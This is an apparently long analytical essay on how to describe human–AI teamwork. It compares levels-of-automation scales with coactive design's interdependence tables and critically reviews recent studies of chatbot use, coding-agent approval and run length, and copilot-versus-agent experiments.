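- **Observability:** each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of what it knows about the task.
- **Predictability:** each party's actions are predictable enough for the other to plan around them.
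- **Directability:** each party can influence what the other does, through commands or through something subtler, such as a warning.

All three apply in both directions, so the assistant must also be able to observe what the manager is doing. The aim is to provide enough of each for the work, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

### How to fill in the table

The method's main tool is an interdependence analysis table. The designer breaks the job into subtasks and lists what each one requires, such as knowledge or the ability to sense something. The designer then lists the possible arrangements, in which each party in turn performs the subtask and the others support it, and colours every cell.

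| Colour | For the performer | For a supporting party |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the ability needed, but not enough | Must help for the work to succeed |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

The colours show where one party could make up for another's weakness. The designer chooses which of these relationships to support and writes down who must observe, predict or direct what. After that, the designer picks interface features that meet those requirements and checks whether each new feature has changed any other row.

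Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot from Terrence Fong's 2001 thesis. The robot could avoid obstacles but could not reliably judge whether it could drive through one (yellow). A person could improve its judgement (also yellow), so the person had to see the obstacle, the robot had to ask at predictable moments, and the answer had to change what the robot did. Fong's solution was a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

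The interdependence table lists possible arrangements for a designer to choose from, whereas a level can only describe an arrangement that someone has already proposed. Bradshaw and colleagues' complaint that levels give designers too little guidance is a fair criticism of the ten-level scale. It is less fair to Parasuraman and colleagues' procedure, which also begins before anything is built, although it starts from a provisional level instead of from what each party can do. The interdependence table also depends partly on the design. IHMC's table for a robotics competition recorded that the operator could see the robot's surroundings, which was true only because the team had already built a video display.

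### Footsteps, a hose and a script

The competition was the Virtual Robotics Challenge, the simulated first phase of a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Twenty-six teams had a remote operator guide a simulated humanoid robot through three tasks: crossing rough ground, connecting a hose, and driving a car. Signals took at least half a second to cross the network.

The team used the table to decide what to build for each part of the hose task. With a half-second delay, an operator could do little to help the robot balance, so the robot had to carry out footsteps itself, and the team put a lot of effort into making its walking reliable. The operator could easily recognise the hose, so the team didn't build software to do it. Either the operator or the robot could position the hand for a grasp, but neither was fully reliable, so the team supported both.

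The table also helped the team diagnose a failure. They had automated the grasp by replaying a recorded sequence of movements, or script, but the grasp kept failing. The robot couldn't verify its own grasp, and the replay gave the operator no chance to do so. The team first let the operator step through the script and see each movement in advance, but any failure still meant starting again with a new script. They then let the operator change, repeat or skip a movement. The ten-level scale can represent the first change, which lets the operator approve or veto each step, but not the second, for the same reason that it has no level for the manager's edit in Episode B.

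In the five hose runs, the team used 50 scripts. Half ran without intervention, and the team recovered from all eight failures. Operators gave 99 per cent of their arm commands through a virtual arm that showed in advance which positions the real one could reach. The team had also kept the older control for moving individual joints. A designer who removed rarely used controls would probably have removed it, but the team would have failed three of the five runs without it.

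IHMC won with 52 points out of 60, against 39 for the runner-up. Its robot fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's, which fits Johnson and colleagues' explanation that the team did well because it could recover from problems. But this is one competition result, reported by the people who invented the method, and the teams differed in many other ways. The script's history is better evidence, because the team changed one feature at a time and saw what went wrong, though this wasn't a controlled experiment either. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method. They claim the method makes the design process repeatable, but one team's success can't establish that.

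### The sign-up session as a set of dependencies

Here is a shortened table for the three episodes that gave the earlier schemes the most trouble.

| Subtask | The manager | The assistant | What each must see of the other | Feature that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B. Decide whom to count | Knows which accounts belong to staff | Can guess, unreliably | She: whom the draft includes. It: what she changed | A plain description of the people counted, which both can edit |
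| B. Write the query | Slow, if she can do it at all | Can do it | She: what the query returns. It: her corrections | A preview of some results beside the query |
| D. Rewrite the address check | Can't while she is away | Can do it | She: each change and the reason for it. It: the limits she has set | A test copy, stated limits, and changes she can undo one by one |
| D. Judge the new check | Can spot bad addresses once she is back | Can run tests, which may miss some | She: what the tests left out. It: what she would count as a failure | A sample of newly accepted addresses, and stopping conditions agreed in advance |
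| E. Notice the trade-off | May not know it exists | Can find it in the code | She: the likely effect of each choice. It: what she has already asked for | A question with estimates attached |
| E. Choose speed or data quality | Can decide | Can't; it doesn't know the firm's priorities | She: how it will apply her answer. It: the answer | A saved preference that she can change |

Episode E doesn't fit on the ten-level scale, but it can be described as an ordinary pair of dependencies. The manager needs the assistant to point out the choice, and the assistant needs her to make it. A role such as "consultant" covers her side, but a designer couldn't tell from it that her answer should come with estimates or that she should be able to change it later.

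In Episode D, the new check could still pass every test but accept bad addresses. The table suggests a partial remedy, which is to show the manager a sample of the addresses that the old check rejected and the new one accepts. She might find the mistake in a minute, whereas a report that all tests had passed would not have shown it. Researchers are actively studying interfaces for this kind of work. *AdaLens* (2026) presents an interactive storyline for monitoring and steering long data analyses by agents, and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) examines more generally how to supervise agents without watching them all the time.

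The table's four colours are still an ordered scale, but they rank each party's ability at one subtask, which is easier to judge than how automated a whole system is.

### When to ask: Horvitz's LookOut

Software designers had worked on a similar idea since the 1990s under the name mixed-initiative interaction, in which either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* set out twelve principles for it. Several, including letting people start or stop a service directly, letting them refine its results, and keeping a shared memory of recent exchanges, anticipate coactive design. Mutlu's slides for an interaction design course still present the paper as the foundational framework for software that acts unprompted.

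Horvitz's example, LookOut, read incoming e-mails and helped people schedule meetings. For each message, it estimated the probability, p, that the user wanted this help. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and draft an appointment. Each option has one value if the user wants help and another if not, and its expected value is:

p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)

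Suppose the values are as follows:

| Option | If the user wants help | If the user doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Asking is better than doing nothing when 0.8p + 0.6(1 − p) exceeds 0.2p + 1.0(1 − p), which happens when p is above 0.4. Acting is better than asking when p is above 0.75. LookOut should therefore ask when p is between 0.4 and 0.75. If unwanted actions do less harm, so that their value rises from 0 to 0.4, the threshold for acting falls to 0.5. This is one reason to let an assistant act more freely in a test copy.

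No single level of automation describes LookOut, because it could take no action on one message, ask the user about the next and draft an appointment for a third. Users could set the thresholds for these responses. LookOut also did less when its confidence was low, showing the relevant week if it couldn't identify a day.

Horvitz's calculation helps determine whether a question is worth asking, which Weiss's initiative axis leaves open. In Episode E, the assistant should ask the manager when a wrong guess about speed and data quality would, on average, be worse for the manager than the interruption. But LookOut had to recognise only one goal, and its developers trained it on about 1,000 messages sorted by relevance to that goal. A general-purpose assistant has no fixed list of goals, so its developers can't set all the calculation's values in advance.

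### Newer work on assistants and teams

*Coco* (2026) describes an assistant for engineers who design AI chips. Two of its developers' early observations fit the coactive view well, one about what the person can observe and the other about what the assistant can. Engineers trusted figures that came with the database query behind them, though they had never trusted a language model's free-form summaries. The developers also found that giving the assistant access to what the user was looking at made the biggest difference in usability between *Coco* and a generic chatbot, more than the quality of the model. Both observations are the developers' own impressions, without a comparison group.

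*Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) offers a way to measure interdependence after the work is done. It studies people and AI agents cooperating on a cooking task, and counts a dependency when one party's action creates a condition that the other's later action requires. In symbols, if party *j* acts first and party *i* acts later, the condition is:

add(*j*'s action) ⊆ pre(*i*'s action)

Here "add" means the facts an action makes true, and "pre" means the facts that must be true before an action can happen. Passing someone an onion that they then put in a pot would count as a dependency. A dependency is constructive only if it contributes to the goal and the object doesn't end up back where it started, for instance by returning to the first cook unchanged.

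In the sign-up session, the manager's approval in Episode C would count as constructive, because the assistant needs it to run the query. Sending the same query back and forth without changing it would not. The measure could show whether a team used the relationships a designer had planned. But it would miss many soft dependencies, such as useful warnings, because they often aren't preconditions for anything.

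### What the table costs

Filling in a full table takes a lot of work. With two parties, each subtask needs four assessments, because either party can perform it while the other supports, and both are assessed each time. The six subtasks above would need 24. If a colleague joined to review the code, each subtask would have three possible performers and need three assessments for each, bringing the total to 54. The designer also needs a task analysis before starting, and must update the table as the design changes. Even then, choosing the features remains "more of an art than a science", as Johnson and colleagues put it.

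They answer that the analysis can save work elsewhere, because it showed their team which software they didn't need to build in the nine months before the competition. That is plausible for a robot that will repeat a few difficult tasks, but a firm probably wouldn't do the analysis for a query it will run once. It could reserve the full table for work where mistakes have serious consequences, such as releasing code to customers, and use the three requirements as a checklist for everything else.

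The table also doesn't produce a simple label. A customer can't compare two products by reading two large tables, and a regulator can't write "sufficient observability" into a rule without defining it for each use. This is a disadvantage for communication, although coactive design was never meant for that. A regulator could still require specific features, such as a working undo button or advance notice of certain actions. Kaber's compromise, which uses levels for a first concept and coactive design for the details, would also keep a simple label.

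Tables are also harder to make for assistants because designers don't know which tasks people will give them. Designers could make tables for recurring tasks, such as drafting a query or editing code, and combine them as needed, but the combinations could still contain dependencies that no single table shows. Alternatively, the assistant could draft a table from its plan at the start of each job for the user to correct. It would then be rating its own reliability, and a rating that was too high would hide the places where it needed help. A firm could instead base those ratings on its own records, such as how often people had to correct the queries the assistant drafted.

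## What data on assistants in use show about the levels

Researchers can also use records of how people use assistants to test the scales. If a scale describes assistants well, coders should be able to assign its levels to real work and mostly agree. If it also predicts what happens to users, experiments that give an assistant more of the work should show the benefits and drawbacks that the older theory predicts. So far there is much more evidence on how well coders can apply the scales than on whether the scales predict effects on users.

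### The Human Agency Scale

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Human Agency Scale to record how much a person needs to be involved in a task. A higher level means more human involvement, the reverse of the driving levels.

| Level | Definition | The answer workers could choose |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The agent does the whole task by itself | No collaboration needed |
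| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best | Limited |
| H3 | Agent and person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone | Moderate |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task successfully | Considerable |
| H5 | The agent can't function without continuous human involvement | Essential |

The Stanford University team surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. Workers rated only tasks they knew, taken from a US Department of Labor database of what people in each occupation do. Separately, 52 AI researchers and developers rated how much human involvement the same 844 tasks would need with the AI systems available at the time.

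H3 was the workers' most common level in 47 of the 104 occupations. The experts rated 16 occupations as mainly H1, including computer programmers and travel agents. Workers and experts gave the same level to only 26.9 per cent of tasks. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5 per cent of tasks, and less for about a quarter.

Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration would be *needed* to complete a task effectively, and recorded an answer of "moderate" as H3. They describe the answers as the level workers desire, and H3 as a wish for equal partnership, but the question doesn't quite support this. A worker could have answered "moderate" without thinking that a worker and an AI system together would outperform either one alone, or even wanting to work with an AI system. "Moderate" is also the middle of five options, which people who are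 unsure tend to choose. A safer reading is that many workers think their tasks would need a fair amount of collaboration.

The experts often disagreed with one another. The team measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The experts' alpha for the Human Agency Scale was 0.511, so they disagreed about half as much as they would have by chance. That is low for people who knew the technology and were given written definitions. The scale is probably not the only cause, since their alpha was just 0.539 when they rated how far current AI could automate each task. It is hard to judge what an AI system can do in a job one has never held, whichever scale is used.

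### The scale applied to 250,000 conversations

Classifying what people have already done should be easier than judging what a task would need. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, tried this with 249,834 conversations held between 25 April and 9 May 2026 on the consumer chatbot version of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. To protect users' privacy, the researchers never read the conversations. They wrote the questions, Anthropic used an AI model to answer them for each conversation, and the researchers received the totals.

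The model put 72 per cent of conversations at H4, 18.2 per cent at H1 or H2, and the rest at H3 or H5. The AI did most of the work more often when people wanted a document. For example, 58.7 per cent of conversations about making presentations were at H1 or H2, compared with 4.9 per cent of those about personal medical guidance.

Nearly every type of task included conversations at several levels. Shao and colleagues conclude that the task alone doesn't determine how much control people keep, and that users decide this in each conversation. That is plausible, but differences between tasks within a category, or the model's mistakes, could explain some of the variation in levels.

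The large share at H4 is hard to interpret because the option's name and definition in the model's instructions don't match. The name is "human leads, AI assists", but the definition is a case in which the AI needs human input to complete the task successfully. Someone who pastes in a contract and asks for a summary has supplied necessary input, but the AI then does all the summarising. A coder could label this request H4 by following the definition, but would probably choose H1 or H2 by following the name.

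The equal-partnership level, H3, has a similar problem. In the team's example, a user asks which synthesiser features in a piece of music. The assistant suggests one model, the user thinks it sounded more like another, and the assistant agrees that this is possible. The user contributed, but the exchange doesn't show that the two did better together than either would have alone. Coders usually can't tell this from a conversation, because they would need to know how each party would have done without the other.

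The model labelled 34 per cent of the conversations as having no task with clear stakes, a group that includes casual chat and plain questions. Yet it left only about 2 per cent without a level for human agency "in completing the task". At least 32 per cent of the conversations therefore have a level even though the same model found no task with clear stakes in them.

### Checks on the classifier

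Shao and colleagues tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. For each question, they labelled ten conversations by hand and compared their labels with an AI model's. The model's labels matched theirs 56 per cent of the time at first, so they rewrote the instructions until the match reached 100 per cent on those conversations.

This was a reasonable way to find unclear instructions, but it does not test accuracy, because the final score comes from the same conversations that guided the rewriting. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be weak evidence, because a model that is right 74 per cent of the time would get all ten right about once in 20 attempts. Ten conversations also provide, on average, fewer than two examples of each of the six possible answers about agency, and the team found no clean example of H5.

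For the next check, the team applied the questions to 10,000 WildChat conversations and measured how evenly the answers were spread:

H_norm = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ÷ log K

Here pᵢ is the share of conversations in category i, and K is the number of categories. The score is 0 if every conversation is in one category and 1 if they are spread evenly. The team reports scores of 0.75 to 0.80 for four other questions, such as how the user engaged with the output. In the Claude data, with 72 per cent of conversations at one level, the score for human agency can't be much above 0.6. The score doesn't measure whether the labels are right. A model that chose labels at random would score close to 1, and a low score may simply mean that most people use a chatbot in the same way.

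Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, classed just over half of chatbot conversations as augmentation, meaning the user learns, gets feedback or works through several versions. The Human Agency Scale treats levels H3 to H5 as augmentation, and by that definition the share is about 82 per cent. The two samples come from different periods, so part of the gap may be a real change in use. But the definitions differ enough to explain much of it, and the claim that "most people use Claude to augment their work" could refer to either figure.

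The broad contrast between asking for a document and asking for advice is probably real despite these problems. Conversations about presentations and medical guidance differ by more than 50 percentage points, and random mistakes are unlikely to produce so large a gap. The exact figure of 72 per cent is much less certain.

### One label for the sign-up session

The study left out Claude's agent products, so its data would not include a session like the product manager's. The definitions can still be applied to such a session.

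| Episode | Level | Why another coder might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A. Lists three likely causes | H2: a one-line request was enough | H1, because the assistant did the rest alone |
| B. Drafts a query, which she edits | H4: it needs her edit to count the right people | H3, if the two did better together |
| C. Runs the query after she approves | H4: it can't proceed without her | H2, because one click is minimal input |
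| D. Rewrites the check, then reports | H1 | H2, because her original request guided the work |
| E. Asks whether speed or data quality matters more | H4: it needs her answer | H2, because her answer is one short sentence |

Episode E has a level here, unlike on the ten-level scale, because H4 covers any human input. For the same reason, setting a goal gets the same code as approving a query. Each conversation gets only one label, so the whole session would probably be coded H4, and the totals would not show that the assistant had rewritten code while the manager was away.

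### What users did with the answers

The study also covered how people engaged with Claude's output. At every degree of risk, they most often adapted it, which means they reworked it substantially to fit their own situation, often over several exchanges. This resembles Episode B, which has no level on the ten-level scale.

| Stakes of the task | Conversations in which the user mainly adapted the output |
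|---|---|
| Private, reversible and minor | 46% |
| Internal, with moderate consequences | 49% |
| Affecting outsiders or hard to undo | 60% |
| Irreversible, or with major public, financial or legal impact | 52% |

Conversations about the riskiest tasks were nearly twice as long as those about the most trivial (12.4 turns against 6.5), and fewer users took the output unchanged (13 per cent against 21). But people adapted and criticised the output less on the riskiest tasks than on tasks one level less risky, and more of them only asked for explanations. Shao and colleagues worried that this could weaken oversight where it matters most. It could equally mean that people take more care to understand advice before acting on it, and the totals don't show which explanation is right.

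About half of all conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer. In 42 per cent of these, the user had left something out and the AI misread the request. The assistant might have avoided some of that friction by asking a question first, as it does in Episode E. When users asked a clarifying question after something went wrong, the friction was productive in 67.1 per cent of cases. An AI model made all these judgements too, after the same limited checks, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But these behaviours are easier to recognise in a transcript than "equal partnership".

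Teaching is another common use that levels describe badly. The assistant taught something in 67 per cent of the 175,000 conversations in which the user was trying to learn, or 47 per cent of the whole sample. The assistant does all the explaining, which suggests a high level of automation, but it can't do the user's task, which is to understand.

### Approval and interruption in a coding agent

Records of agent use need less interpretation, because the software logs when a user approves an action or stops the work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used such records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It drew on millions of interactions with the agent and with Claude's programming interface, which other firms use to build products.

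New users let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 per cent, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often.

A user who switches from approving each action to automatic approval moves from level 5 to level 7 or 8 on the short ten-level list, and from approver towards observer among Feng and colleagues' five user roles. That user may still watch closely and interrupt the assistant to keep control, but neither classification records interruptions.

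The extra interruptions don't prove that, though. Someone who is asked to approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have little need to interrupt it. Once approval is automatic, interrupting is the main way left to stop it. More interruptions and fewer refusals could therefore reflect the same amount of disagreement. Finding out whether people supervise less as they gain experience would require adding refusals and interruptions together and comparing the total with how often the agent went wrong.

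Anthropic interprets the rise in automatic approval as a gradual build-up of trust, but notes that Claude Code asks for manual approval by default, so some people may have taken a while to choose the setting they prefer. The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before that point, and their leaving could explain part of the rise even if no individual's habits changed.

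Resilient Cyber also gives an overall approval rate of 93 per cent, in an article that questions how much protection human approval provides. The rate alone doesn't show this. If 7 per cent of the agent's requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 93 per cent, but so might someone who approved almost every request and refused the rest at random. The useful figure would be the share of bad requests that people refused, which can be calculated only if someone independently identifies the bad requests.

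### Run length

The study's other main measure was how long Claude Code works before it stops. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, and Anthropic took this as a sign that better models were not the only cause.

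The longest turns are a very small part of what people do with the agent. In a passage reproduced on the website Ftrain, Anthropic puts the 99.9th percentile of turn length at about 42 minutes and says the median turn is much shorter. The longest turns could double in length without the typical user noticing.

Run length measures how long the work goes on without the person having to do anything, which matters to someone deciding whether she can leave the room. It is not a level of automation, because it can change while the division of work stays the same. If the assistant in Episode D ran twice as fast, it would finish the same repair in half the time. A long run may also consist largely of waiting for slow tests.

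Anthropic compared its figure with an estimate by the evaluation group METR that a Claude model could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours, and concluded that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. The comparison doesn't show this, though it may be true, because METR's figure measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the model runs, as Anthropic itself notes. An agent that finished a five-hour task in 40 minutes would match both figures without its user having held it back at all. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published a few months later, was less careful about this distinction and described METR as finding that a newer model "could work for 'at least' 16 hours".

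### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic returned to levels for its R&D Automation Index, which grades how much of the company's own AI research and development Claude does. At level AL4, Claude "leads" the work and people supervise it. Anthropic put AL4's share of the work at under 1 per cent in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August.

The share of work that has reached AL4 is a sounder summary than an average level, because it only requires deciding whether each piece of work meets that threshold. But the share depends on how the work is divided. If Claude leads one large project and people lead three small ones, Claude leads a quarter of the projects, but its project may take most of the hours.

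The main reason for caution is that Anthropic's own models made the ratings, as the company acknowledges. "Leads" is a judgement about whose contribution mattered most, and a model that reads a project's records can easily miss decisions that people made in conversation and did not write down. The ratings would then overstate Claude's share. This would distort the level more than the trend, unless staff also began to record fewer of their decisions. An increase from under 1 to 26 per cent is large enough that something probably changed, but people who did not build the rater need to check the size of the change. Outside researchers could, for instance, rate a sample of the same projects without seeing the models' answers.

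### Copilots against agents

None of the experiments that Onnasch and her colleagues pooled involved generative AI, but researchers have begun to run similar ones with assistants.

In *Code with Me or for Me*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) compared two degrees of automation in programming. The lower was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code in an editor and answers questions in a chat panel. The higher was OpenHands, an agent that edits files, runs programs and corrects its own mistakes. Twenty students who already used Copilot every week but had never used a coding agent spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order. They fixed bugs, added features, or collected and analysed data from the web. The team chose problems that the agent had failed to solve by itself.

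| Expected from more automation | Result with the agent compared with the copilot |
|---|---|
| Better routine performance | 60% of tasks correct, against 25% (p = 0.02) |
| Less workload | Less mental effort by the students' own account (p = 0.0006) |
| Poorer awareness | 55% understood the copilot's output better, but the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.07) |
| Worse performance after the AI makes an error | No measurement |

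The gain of 35 percentage points is large, although it corresponds to only about 12 successes against 5. On average, students who succeeded with the agent spent 12.5 minutes of their own time, and those who succeeded with the copilot spent 25.1. But the copilot figure covers the whole session, while the agent figure leaves out the time the agent spent working, even if the student sat and watched, as one participant complained of doing. With that time included, the agent sessions took 27.9 minutes. The agent therefore saved time only for students who had something else to do and felt able to stop watching it.

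The two products differed in their tools as well as their level. OpenHands could browse the web and run code, while copilot users did much of this themselves. Both data-analysis problems required collecting data from the web, and only students using OpenHands solved them. The result therefore combines the effect of a higher level of automation with the effect of more tools. The copilot's own level also varied, since its chat panel had a mode that chose which files to change, proposed commands, and waited for the user to accept the edits.

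The students' comments suggest possible drawbacks of the higher level. One said that the copilot's "bad code and errors" helped them understand the changes. Another asked the agent why it had created ten files with more than 1,000 lines each. Most of the group would rather have kept using the copilot, although they got fewer correct results with it. Chen and colleagues also suspect that checking takes even more effort with an agent than with a copilot. They cite a study by Mozannar and colleagues in which programmers spent 22.4 per cent of their time verifying suggested code.

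The last row of the table is the most serious gap, because worse performance when automation fails is half of the lumberjack effect. Forty per cent of the agent attempts ended without a correct result, but it is unclear how many students missed a mistake by the agent and how many ran out of time. An experiment could test for this effect directly by planting the same error in both systems' work and recording how many people catch it, how long they take and whether they can repair it. The students were also new to agents, so their results may not apply to people who have used agents for hundreds of sessions.

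*Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment with older language models, compared three conditions instead of two. Its 131 participants wrote with no AI suggestions, with suggestions for the next sentence, and with suggestions for the next paragraph. Paragraph suggestions improved the quality and speed of writing, but sentence suggestions brought no significant benefit. Performance did not rise evenly with the amount the AI did, much as Endsley and Kaber found with their simulated control task. People also felt less ownership of the text when they had help.

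### Findings that need a level and findings that don't

One way to judge what levels add to this evidence is to try to state each result without them.

| Finding | Without a level |
|---|---|
| Humans lead in 72% of Claude conversations | Impossible, because the level is the finding |
| Workers and experts agree on 26.9% of tasks | Impossible, for the same reason |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | Impossible |
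| Experienced users rely more on automatic approval | Count the sessions with that setting switched on |
| The longest runs of Claude Code have nearly doubled | Give the minutes |
| People mostly rework what the chatbot produces | Count the conversations in which they do |
| Students solved more problems with an agent than with a copilot | Name the two products |

The first three depend on someone's judgement of who led the work or how much a person was needed, and the checks on those judgements are weak. The findings about approvals, minutes and correct programs rest on logs and tests that another team could repeat. The finding about reworking is between the two in reliability, because an AI model had to recognise the reworking, but it is at least a specific action a person took.

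Levels could still be useful for generalising beyond the products in an experiment. Suppose a firm is considering an assistant that edits several files but waits for approval before running anything. It does more than a chat panel and less than OpenHands, so a level scale puts it between the two. The firm can't infer from this that its staff would solve an intermediate share of such problems, about 40 per cent. In the writing experiment, the intermediate condition was hardly better than no help. Researchers could test whether levels predict anything here by comparing at least three of them with the same model, tools, tasks and planted errors.
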